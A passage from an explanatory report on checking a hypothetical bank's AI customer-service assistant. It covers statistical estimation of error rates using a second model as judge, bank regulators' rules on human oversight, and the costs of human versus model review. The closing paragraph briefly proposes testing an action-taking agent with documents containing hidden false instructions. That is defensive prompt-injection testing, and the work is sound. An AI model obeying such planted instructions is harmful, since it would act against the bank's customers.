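The limit assumes that people read a uniform random sample. The bank can do better by using the second model to help choose which drafts people read.

In two-phase sampling, the model first judges every draft, and people then read a random sample of those it flagged and a separate random sample of those it passed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends this kind of design and gives rules for choosing the size of each phase. It notes that organisations commonly use expert ratings only to check how good the model is and then discard them, although the ratings could also improve the final estimate.

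About 17% of the drafts that the second model flags are wrong, compared with 0.1% of those it passes. Flagged drafts are therefore much harder to predict, but there are far fewer of them. The usual rule is to divide the sample in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. For the bank, this means sampling 44 flagged and 156 passed drafts a night, or about 1,330 and 4,670 a month.

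Suppose the readers find 226 wrong answers among the month's flagged drafts and six among the passed ones. The bank weights each result by the group's share of all drafts:

2.39% × (226 / 1,330) + 97.61% × (6 / 4,670) = 0.41% + 0.13%

The estimated error rate is 0.53% after rounding, and the expected margin for this design is about ±0.1 percentage points. People would have to read about 18,500 drafts in a simple random sample to get the same margin, so using the second model this way helps far more than the 15% gain from tuning. The design also gives a rough estimate of the model's detection rate, 0.41/0.53, or 76%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%, because the estimate is based on only six missed errors.

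The readers shouldn't know which group a draft comes from, since that would reveal the model's verdict. They are also slightly less likely to find shared faults, because the nightly chance that their sample includes any of the ten wrong answers the second model passes falls from 18% to 15%.

If a manager stopped reading the second pile because it had only six errors, compared with 226 in the first, the bank would estimate an error rate of 0.4% and have no evidence about the second pile. The estimate wouldn't change even if another outdated document caused 100 more wrong answers a day, as long as the second model relied on the same document.

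*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version of the design in which each output has its own probability π of going to a more reliable rater. When that rater's verdict differs from the model's, the method divides the difference by π. So π can't be zero for any output, and it shouldn't be so small that a single error dominates the estimate.

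The same paper derives how to divide a budget between the model and the better rater. If people read a fixed share of the outputs that the model judges, the best share is

π = √[ (c_m / c_h) × D / (V − D) ]

Here c_m and c_h are the costs of a model verdict and a human verdict, D is the average squared difference between the model and human verdicts, and V is the variance of the human verdicts. If D is too close to V, or larger, the formula no longer applies and the bank should spend the whole budget on human verdicts.

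For the second model, D is 0.021 and V is 0.005, so under the rule, the bank would drop the model. But if the bank first replaces each verdict with the probability that the draft is wrong, about 17% for a flagged draft and 0.1% for a passed one, D falls to 0.0043, just below V. If a human verdict costs 1,000 times as much as a model's, people should then read about 8% of the drafts that the model judges. With 6,000 human readings a month, the bank would need the model to judge only about 73,000 drafts for this purpose, but it has the model judge all 300,000 to stop wrong answers from reaching customers.

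When π can vary, the best rule is to make it proportional to the typical size of the model's error on each type of output, up to a maximum of 1. For the bank, this means reading flagged drafts about 12 times as often as passed ones, which gives the split of 44 and 156 above.

In one of the paper's tests, which compared two chatbots, the variable rule reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. The "better rater" in that test was a larger language model rather than a person, and the researchers could set the rule in advance using data from other chatbots. On answers that people had labelled, varying the rate gained little over a fixed rate, partly because the model predicted its own errors poorly. The bank should probably start with the two groups and add finer ones only when its own data support them.

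### Can several models replace the readers?

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method that would let a bank compare several models' verdicts instead of collecting human labels. The method requires the models' mistakes to be independent of one another after accounting for the true answer and measurable features of the task, such as its difficulty. If independence is doubtful and an organisation can collect human labels, the paper recommends methods that use them.

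Both conditions hold at the bank, where several models might all rely on the old fee sheet. The calculation can't correct for an error that every model makes unless something in the data reveals it.

### After a model or prompt changes

People generally have to label new answers when the assistant changes. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction can work with old labels if the second model's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose the error rate of the bank's assistant doubles to 1% while those two rates hold. The second model now flags 2.78% of drafts, and the formula correctly gives 1%. Prediction-powered inference with last month's human labels would subtract last month's overstatement of 1.89 percentage points and give 0.89%.

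This is why researchers recommend different methods. Chen and colleagues prefer tuned prediction-powered inference because it is more precise when people label a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the error rate differs between the labelled outputs and the new ones. The bank has people reading outputs every night, so it has little reason to rely on old labels.

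A judge's rates of accepting correct and wrong answers often depend on the system it judges, so reusing them for another system is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by 38 percentage points for Qwen but only 9 for Gemma. With one set of calibration labels for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

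The bank could make the same mistake with a much better judge. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes longer answers, and the second model's false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 2.3%. The assistant is no less accurate, but the old calibration would give an error rate of 0.88% instead of 0.5%. Managers might then reverse a good update.

A change in customers' questions can have the same effect if the second model raises more false alarms about overdrafts than about lost cards. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a way to let the judge's rates vary between groups of outputs. The bank would still need human labels from each group.

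The bank can replace the second model more easily than the assistant, because it can run the new model on drafts that people have already labelled and compare its verdicts with theirs. After a change to the assistant's model, prompt or documents, the bank needs labels for the new answers, so it should start a new estimate from that date instead of combining the results with earlier ones.

Fiedler recommends that reports of judge-based results state how the figure was corrected, how many human labels the correction used and whether those labels came from the same system. Fiedler also recommends giving confidence intervals, including for the judge's own rates, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or unstable. At the bank, a manager could then see whether an error rate for the new assistant still relies on labels from the old one.

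The flag rate can serve as an early warning. If the second model's false-alarm rate doubled to 4%, it would flag about 438 drafts a day instead of 239, far outside the normal daily variation. The bank wouldn't know at first whether the assistant or the second model had got worse, but people could find out by reading 100 of the flagged drafts. About nine would contain errors if false alarms had doubled, compared with about 55 if the extra flags were all real errors.

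A fall in the detection rate is harder to notice. If the rate halved to 40%, the second model would flag only about 20 fewer drafts a day, which could easily be due to chance. The bank can check for this with little effort by running the second model on a stored set of seeded errors after every change, because nobody has to read the errors again.

The flag rate can also rise when the error rate falls. Suppose the bank removes the old fee sheet from the assistant's documents but leaves a copy in the second model's. The assistant now gives ten more customers a day the right withdrawal fee, and the second model flags all ten answers as wrong. The error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, while the number of flags rises from 239 to 249.

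## What do regulators ask for, and what do firms do?

US bank examiners ask how banks check their language-model systems, though regulators don't require any particular arrangement. Two documents from 2026 give some idea of what examiners look for.

### The US guidance of April 2026

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. Bankers call the new guidance SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), in which it also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

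The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies kept the idea of effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and standing, but they now say that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". On this view, the invented bank gets no credit just because its four reviewers report to the chief risk officer. The reviewers would have to show what they tested, what they found and what changed as a result. An engineer from a neighbouring product team could review the system equally well, given enough knowledge, objectivity and influence.

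Rigour is a sensible standard for judging a finished review, since a separate department can do poor work, but it is a less safe guide to setting one up. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully under a system in which the plants no longer chose and paid them. The US agencies do tell banks to consider conflicts of interest, such as differing incentives between the people who develop models and those who validate them. But rigour is harder for an examiner to check than an organisation chart, because judging it may mean redoing part of the review.

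The agencies give internal auditors a narrower job. Auditors check whether the validation is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, but generally don't repeat the validation. At the bank, an auditor would check that the risk team had asked the assistant about withdrawal fees, and that the builders had fixed any problems the team found.

The agencies also want banks to consider the combined risk from all their models, including shared data or assumptions, such as the old fee sheet, that could make several models wrong at once. However, the guidance doesn't apply to the assistant or the second model.

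### What the guidance leaves out

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions), which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". They also exclude software that only follows fixed rules.

Read literally, the guidance does not cover the assistant, the second model, or an ordinary program that compares quoted fees with the price list. But if the bank replaced the second model with a small statistical classifier that estimated the probability of an error in each draft, the guidance would probably cover the classifier. Oddly, the bank would then have more detailed guidance for the classifier than for the assistant it checks.

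The agencies say in a footnote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance excludes. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described the request as planned.

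The OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026), which summarises a Reuters report that relied on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners ask about higher-risk uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. So far they have treated these conversations mainly as fact-finding and have not mandated specific practices.

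An opinion article in American Banker predicts that examiners will ask banks what effective challenge they have for generative AI, despite the exclusion. It points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, so an arrangement on paper proves little. The invented bank would have a fairly good answer, because it could show the examiner the signed refusal to pay for better Polish answers and the changes the builders made after the risk team's review.

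### An examiner's guide to "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54, introduces a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, as well as their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities, so the framework also covers systems that don't outperform people, such as a chatbot that quotes fees. The agency prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

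The OCC's framework for examiners sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), nevertheless advises banks that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider.

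The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human "on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

If people at the bank had to approve all 10,000 drafts a day, at three minutes each, the work would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Customers would also have to wait. The bank instead has a human in the loop only for the 239 drafts that the second model flags, and the rest go straight to customers.

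The complaints readers see some of those answers the next morning. They are on the loop if they can act on an error, for instance by switching off answers about withdrawal fees and sending those questions to human agents, to protect the next day's customers. They are only observers if all they can do is add the error to a monthly report. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may document in advance which circumstances call for human review or suspension. For example, the bank could decide to suspend answers about a fee after one confirmed error, until somebody finds the cause.

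A second model can't provide either kind of human control by itself. A bank can use one to select which drafts a person sees, but calling the model's output "human oversight" would misuse the term.

### More control where mistakes cost more

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC mentions tighter limits on what a system may do alone, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. It suggests classifying risk by these consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. By its reasoning, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

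Suppose the bank lets its assistant transfer money at a customer's request. The bank can refund a customer who relied on a wrong fee, but it may never recover a payment to the wrong account. It could therefore require a person to approve every transfer to a new recipient, while still sending answers about fees automatically. If customers request 100 such transfers a day, approving them takes about five hours at three minutes each, which is practical, unlike approving every answer.

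According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. The firm adds that banks may adapt validation to how fast a system changes, how much its outputs vary and how far it relies on models that a supplier keeps updating. Errors by the bank's assistant have minor consequences, but the assistant changes quickly, its outputs vary widely and it relies heavily on such models. The bank therefore has a good case for frequent, largely automatic tests and only occasional reviews by the risk team.

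The OCC also lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" among the framework's 16 components. It groups this with testing, documentation and vendor risk under "assurance", which it defines as evidence that controls continue to work. For the bank, this means that besides checking the assistant, somebody has to check that the second model still detects errors and that the readers still notice them.

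According to the law firm's summary, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The bank's nightly random sample is much better at measuring average performance than at catching rare events, which a stratified sample would help with.

The OCC leaves much to the examiner's judgment. Most of its framework uses words such as "may" and "could", which lets banks fit controls to their own systems but makes it hard to say when a weak arrangement has become unacceptable.

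### Who would notice a weak review?

The OCC and the FDIC have also narrowed what their examiners criticise. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports new standards meant to focus attention on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. This could discourage reviews that exist mainly to produce paperwork, but supervisors could also overlook a poor review until it causes a large loss.

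The wrong withdrawal fee would cause no such loss. If ten customers a day each withdraw $200 after the assistant tells them the fee is 1% rather than 2%, together they pay $20 a day more than they expected, or about $7,300 a year. That is negligible for a bank with over $30 billion in assets, so the bank shouldn't assume that an examiner looking for financial risks will find the fault. The fault still matters to the customers, and as Morrison Foerster point out, using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

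Some risk managers worry that US authorities are leaving more of this work to banks' own auditors instead of outside examiners, which could compromise independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*). Auditors can be independent of the product team and still depend on the bank for their salaries, while outside examiners are not on the bank's payroll.

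### Rules outside the United States

British supervisors give a separate review function a more explicit role. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The authority expects independent validators to keep challenging how a bank develops and uses its models. Its definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so systems that produce text aren't automatically excluded. A second model could run some of the tests, but it couldn't replace the people who must form a judgement and get the bank to act on it.

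Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline covers AI and machine learning, and the supervisor expects reviewers to be independent of a model's developers. A second model alone would not meet this expectation either. The Royal Bank of Canada has had difficulty hiring expert reviewers, which suggests that the expectation may be expensive to meet.

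The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They cover generative AI and agents, and their controls include human oversight, testing and monitoring. A second model could help with testing and monitoring but could not provide the human oversight.

The EU AI Act differs in that its strictest duties depend on what a system is for. IBM's comparison of the Act with the US guidance lists human oversight among the requirements for high-risk systems, along with monitoring after release to detect declining performance or unintended harm. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to override or stop the system and to remain aware of automation bias. They don't have to belong to a separate team, but a second model alone couldn't satisfy the article, because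 the overseers must be people. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under the EU AI Act, assessing a person's creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use, but explaining a bank's fees normally isn't. The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit assessment were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

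### Few banks measure whether human review works

Most of these rules include human oversight. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports on a survey suggesting that only one in five banks use tools to monitor the effectiveness of human review of generative AI or large language models, while others rely on judgement.

The survey was small. Six banks said they measured effectiveness, made up of four of the six global systemically important banks that answered and two smaller "challenger" banks. If those six are a fifth of the total, about 30 banks took part. Even for a random sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 39%. Banks that answer a survey about model risk may also take the subject more seriously than those that don't, in which case one in five is too high.

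Four of the six largest banks measured effectiveness, compared with two of the remaining two dozen or so. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The largest banks probably have more staff for this work and more uses of AI to oversee, though the survey doesn't establish whether that explains the gap.

It also doesn't show that review works better at the banks that measure it. Those banks track hit rates, escalations and error detection, and such figures can mislead. If a hit rate is the share of flagged drafts that a human agent confirms as wrong, it should be about 17% at the invented bank. It would rise to 100% if the agents grew careless and agreed with every flag.

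A count of detected errors is just as ambiguous. The bank's readers check 6,000 answers a month, of which about 30 are wrong. If they notice four in five of the errors, they find 24. Suppose the count falls to 15. The assistant's error rate may have fallen from 0.5% to about 0.3%, or the readers may now be missing half the errors. A manager could report the drop as good news in either case. Seeded errors would help show which had happened.

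## Which design finds the most faults for the money?

Suppose the bank can pay for ten hours of human checking a day, enough for 200 answers at three minutes each. The readers could check answers that a second model flagged, a random sample of all answers, or some of each. Checking flagged answers turns up far more errors per hour, but only a random sample can reveal a fault that the second model never flags.

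The assistant still gives 10,000 answers a day, 50 of them wrong, and the readers notice 80% of the errors they read. The second model is now the cheaper one from the earlier calculations. It detects 70% of wrong answers and flags 5% of correct ones. The bank runs it overnight on the day's log, so customers already have the answers when the readers start work the next morning.

### What ten hours of checking finds

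The second model flags about 532 answers a day, of which 35 are wrong. Reading all the flagged answers would take about 27 hours and confirm 28 errors. In ten hours, readers can check 200 flagged answers chosen at random, which contain about 13 errors, and confirm 10.5 of them. If they read 200 answers drawn from the whole day instead, they confirm 0.8. Readers therefore confirm 13 times as many errors per hour when they read flagged answers, even though about 14 in 15 flags are false alarms.

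The readers could do better still if the model ranked its flags and they started at the top. They can check only 2% of the day's answers, so the bank needs a ranking that puts many errors in its first 2%. AUROC, the usual measure of how well a score separates wrong answers from correct ones, is a poor guide to this. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that AUROC gives equal weight to results for a team that can review 80% of outputs and for one that can review 5%. In one of the paper's tests, on school mathematics, two ways of ranking answers had AUROCs too close to tell apart, but when people could review only 5% of the answers, one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other.

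Probes, which are small programs that predict errors from signals inside the model, ranked answers for review better than methods based on the model's visible output. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested both on financial questions. With enough staff to review 20% of the answers, probes caught 26% to 40% of the errors the model made confidently, while the output-based rankings caught 7% to 25%. The bank can't use a probe on its supplier's model because it has no access to the model's internal signals.

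The second model could also rate how serious each problem is. This would help most with rare, severe errors, such as telling a customer to share a security code. If the model detects 70% of these too, readers who check a random 200 flags have a 21% chance of catching any particular one. If they always checked the most serious flags first, the chance could rise to 56%. But such ratings are unreliable. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other developers rated 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false alarms as major or critical.

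### When the missed errors share a cause

The second model misses 15 errors a day. Suppose they all come from an old list of overdraft charges that both systems use. The readers could check flags for a year and never find this fault, because the second model flags none of these errors.

If the readers check 200 random answers a day, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong overdraft charge within 13 days, according to the sample-size formula. On average, they catch the first after about four days.

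The bank could also split the work, using 150 checks on flagged answers and 50 on random ones. The readers would confirm about 7.9 errors a day from the flags and 0.2 from the sample. They would take 17 days on average to catch a wrong overdraft charge, and 50 days to have a 95% chance of catching it. The bank would confirm about a quarter fewer errors in exchange for some protection against a fault it would otherwise never find.

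A reader who catches one wrong charge may correct it without recognising a pattern. If nobody looks for a common cause until the third wrong charge, reaching a 95% chance of finding three takes 27 days with 200 random answers a day and 105 days with 50. The bank can avoid most of this extra delay by tracing every error in the random sample to its source. The sample of 50 produces about one confirmed error every five days, so even an hour's investigation of each would cost little.

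The designs can be compared by the number of wrong answers that the bank corrects or prevents in the 91 days after the old list enters the document store. If the bank removes the list as soon as a reader catches one wrong charge, the totals are about 960 for flags alone, 1,350 for random answers alone and 1,850 for the split. If the bank removes it only after three, the total for flags alone is still about 960, but random answers alone give 1,230 and the split 1,380. This count overstates the relative benefit of flags because it gives corrected and prevented errors equal weight, even though a corrected error may already have cost the customer money.

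Under these assumptions, the best number of random checks a day is about 50 if one wrong charge is enough to expose the fault, and about 90 if it takes three.

### What the models cost

The price of a model's check depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) measured this for a company's judge model, which checks whether database queries answer people's questions. The average check used 2,047 input tokens and 284 output tokens. Their dollar figures are less useful because they put Claude Opus 4.7 at $30 per 1,000 checks, but the token counts and prices they give come to $52.

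Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. At those prices and token counts, checking all 10,000 of the bank's answers would cost $3.47 a day with either model. It would cost $69 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, $277 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $347 with GPT-6 Astra. Both companies halve their prices for batch work that can wait, such as an overnight run.

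The bank's checks could need much more text. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the daily cost would rise to about $17 with Haiku and $1,360 with Fable. Long retrieved documents would also lengthen the input.

These prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its community forum. A day of the bank's checks would have cost $37.50 before the cut and $7.50 after it, and would now cost half that with GPT-6 Luna. A comparison of designs from early 2026 may therefore overstate the cost of a second model several times over.

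### What the people cost

If readers cost the bank $40 an hour, including overheads, ten hours of reading a day cost $400 and each check costs $2. The bank pays about $38 for each error the readers confirm when they check answers flagged by a Haiku-priced model, compared with $500 when they check answers chosen at random.

Published costs of human review vary widely because the tasks differ. Liu and colleagues budget $15 to $30 for people to settle about 95 disputed queries, or 16 to 32 cents each. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts the labour cost of reviewing one research proposal at $54.90, against $0.0046 for a model to compare two proposals. The model has to compare every pair, so 30 proposals require 435 comparisons, which cost $2 in total. Reviewing each of the 30 once costs $1,647 in labour, about 820 times as much.

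Few studies report the cost per error found, which is the figure the bank most needs. Song could not calculate it because the experiment recorded token counts for only four of the ten conditions. Lovejoy reports that Anterior reviews tens of thousands of medical cases with fewer than ten clinical experts, while an unnamed competitor hired more than 800 nurses. We can't tell which company reviews more efficiently without knowing the competitor's caseload and how many errors each company missed.

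### Better flags or more readers?

A false alarm costs the bank $2 of a reader's time, nearly 6,000 times what a verdict from Haiku costs. The bank should therefore judge a second model mainly by how much reading time its false alarms waste.

The better second model from the earlier sections detects 80% of errors and flags only 2% of correct answers. It flags 239 answers a day, and checking 200 of them confirms about 27 errors instead of 10.5. If this model cost as much as Sonnet, the bank would pay an extra $66 a day, or about $4 for each additional confirmed error. At Fable's price, it would pay $17 for each one. Paying people to read more of the cheaper model's flags would cost $38 per additional error, so the bank should improve its flags before it hires more readers.

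That advice holds only if the more expensive model performs better on the bank's answers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and tested twelve AI reviewers. Three leading models were given the same one-sentence prompt. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small models trained specifically on reviewing found less than 3%.

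Better instructions can be cheaper than a better model. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced the single-sentence prompt with 978 lines of detailed guidance, detection rates on the same papers rose to 37.3% for Gemini and 53.3% for Claude, though GPT-5.5 barely improved. A prompt that long makes every check more expensive, but providers can reduce the added cost by storing the repeated text. Anthropic charges a tenth of its usual input price, or less, each time stored text is reused.

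The study also gives the bank a reason to make the second model consult a current source. One reviewer, the coding agent Claude Code, could download the cited papers but never did. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, had to read them, and it found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 27%. It had no such lead on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. No model will already know the bank's new overdraft charges, so a program should give the second model the current list at every check.

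A panel of models can be expensive because people have to settle its disagreements. Liu and colleagues recommend three strong judges for important work, with a person deciding whenever they disagree. The three disagreed on 10.3% of test cases. At that rate, the bank's staff would have to read 1,030 answers a day, which would take more than 50 hours. When the researchers added a fourth, weak judge, the panel was unanimous on only 29% of cases. They had chosen many disputed cases, so the bank's judges would disagree less often, but a cheap extra judge could still add far more to the cost of reading than to the cost of tokens.

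### What the review team adds for its price

Suppose that, besides the team of four described earlier, the bank considers a team of two people who work three weeks each quarter, or 240 hours in all. At $100 an hour, the smaller team costs $24,000 a quarter, or $264 a day.

The same money would buy 132 more checks a day. With these added to the bank's 50 random answers, readers would have a 95% chance of catching a wrong overdraft charge within 14 days. The team would find the fault only if its tests covered overdrafts, and even then the wrong charges would have been going out for six or seven weeks on average. Daily reading is better value for errors that an ordinary reader can recognise.

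The team is worth its cost when it finds errors that readers can't recognise, such as the mistake in the specification for payment holidays. If ten customers a day ask about payment holidays, finding that mistake would improve 910 answers in the next quarter, at about $26 each. Answers in later quarters would also be better, at no further cost.

A team can also find rare, severe errors before any customer meets one, if somebody thinks of the right test.

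### The designs compared

The table uses the cheaper second model, at Haiku's price. The severe-error row gives the chance of catching one particular error that occurs once. The shared-fault row assumes the second model misses all 15 errors a day.

| | 200 flags | 200 random answers | 150 flags and 50 random | Review team | 150 and 50, plus team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per day | $403 | $400 | $403 | $264 | $667 |
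| Organisational independence | Good if the builders don't control the model's settings | Good if the builders don't run the draw | Good if both conditions hold | Good with its own budget and chain of command | Good if all these conditions hold |
| Independence of errors | Weak, since people see only what the model flags | Fairly good, since people use a current source | Weak for flags, fairly good for the sample | Good if the team writes its own tests | Strongest of the five |
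| Delay | Next day | Next day | Next day | Up to 13 weeks | Next day for answers, up to 13 weeks for tests |
| Scattered errors confirmed per day | 10.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | Few | 8.1 |
| Shared fault, time for a 95% chance | Never | 13 days | 50 days | Next review, if the tests cover it | 50 days, or the next review if sooner |
| One severe error | 21% | 1.6% | 16% | Depends on the tests | 16%, plus whatever the tests prevent |
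| Wrong specification | Very unlikely to find it | Very unlikely to find it | Very unlikely to find it | Best chance | Best chance |

For a customer-service assistant like this one, the split with a small team is the most sensible choice. It costs about two-thirds more than the split alone, but only the team has a good chance of finding a wrong specification. A bank that can't afford both should keep the split and pay for a thorough specification review before launch and after each major change.

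None of these arrangements stops a wrong answer from reaching the customer. To prevent this, the bank would have to run the second model before sending each answer and have people check all 532 flagged drafts promptly. The checking would take 27 hours of reading a day and cost about $1,065. The cost per confirmed error would still be $38, but the bank would catch these errors before they did any harm.

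### When the ranking changes

Changing the readers' 80% detection rate would hardly affect the ranking, because the same rate applies to flagged and randomly sampled answers. The size of the shared fault affects it much more.

Over 91 days, the split beats flags alone only if the fault causes at least about five wrong answers a day. The 50 random checks take so long to find a smaller fault that the readers would do more good by checking flags. Random answers alone beat flags alone only if the fault causes about 11 or more wrong answers a day, and they never beat the split. These thresholds assume that the bank acts on the first wrong answer it catches. They would be lower over a longer period, because a fault that the flags never reveal keeps causing wrong answers for as long as the document stays in place.

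The ranking also depends on the second model being unable to detect the fault at all. The model flags 5.3% of all answers. If it flags a higher share of the wrong overdraft charges, 200 flagged answers will contain more of them than 200 random answers, and checking flags will find the fault sooner. If it flagged three of the 15 wrong charges each day, readers who check only flagged answers would catch the first after about one day on average, compared with four days for readers of random answers.

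A model that accepts the old charges as correct might still flag some of these answers by accident, since it flags 5% of correct answers. If its false alarms were spread evenly across every kind of answer, checking its flags would find the overdraft fault almost as quickly as reading answers at random. The bank shouldn't rely on this, because false alarms probably cluster in particular kinds of answer, such as long or unusual ones.

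The random sample is worth its cost only for faults that the second model almost always misses. The bank can't list those faults in advance, so it has good reason to keep a modest sample running even in months when the sample finds nothing.

### Few decisions with high stakes

Suppose another system at the bank drafts 20 recommendations a day on whether to write off part of a customer's debt. Ten hours of reading allows half an hour for each, so people should read them all, and the bank doesn't need a model to choose which ones to read.

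It should still have a second model check every draft. Even at Fable's price, 20 checks of the size that Liu and colleagues measured would cost 55 cents a day, and checking 20 times as much text would cost only $11 a day. If the reader misses 20% of errors and the model misses 30%, both would miss the same 6% of errors if their misses were independent, or about 11% if their misses had a correlation of 0.3. The reader should reach a decision before seeing the model's verdict.

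Low volume makes the error rate hard to measure. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers who read them all and miss no errors would need 15 days to have a 95% chance of finding an error. A review team should therefore test the system on past and invented cases before launch. It should also spend much of its time on the rules for writing off debt, since a mistake in those rules could affect every customer.

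### An internal drafting tool

An error does less harm in a tool that helps staff write internal emails and meeting notes, because the author normally reads the draft before sending it. That check can fail, as it did with the doctors who sent faulty drafts to patients, but few errors in meeting notes do lasting harm.

A cheap second model could check 2,000 drafts a day for about 70 cents and flag possible errors for the author, who knows what the text should say. Someone outside the team that built the tool could also read 100 finished documents a month, which takes five hours. If that reader found no errors, the error rate would probably be below about 4%, allowing for errors that readers miss. That estimate is too imprecise for customer service but good enough for meeting notes.

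The bank doesn't need a quarterly team review for this tool unless staff start to use it for something else. If they paste its drafts into letters to customers, the bank should review those letters the same way it reviews the assistant's answers.

### An agent that takes actions

When a system can move money or delete records, a check the next morning may come too late. The bank needs a check before each risky action, even if it slows the system down.

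*Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) measured the delay added by a language-model reviewer in a system that detects ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. The model reviewed 31% of 12,439 cases. The average decision time rose from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, and the slowest 5% of decisions took at least 23 seconds. The average cost of analysis doubled, while F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, improved by only 0.004. Ransomware could lock many files in 23 seconds, though a customer making a payment can easily wait that long.

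Fixed rules should come first because they are fast and the second model can't override them. For example, a program can reject any transfer above the customer's limit. The second model could then check the remaining transfers, while a person still approves payments to new recipients. If the agent makes 1,000 transfers a day and the model stops 5% of the legitimate ones, people will have to release about 50 payments a day, which takes two and a half hours.

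The bank also needs a random sample of the agent's complete runs, including the records it changed and its messages to the customer. The review team should test the agent on a copy of the bank's systems, using payments that fail halfway and documents with false instructions hidden in them. This testing should get a larger share of the budget for an agent than for the assistant, because a single error by an agent can cost more than a year of checks.
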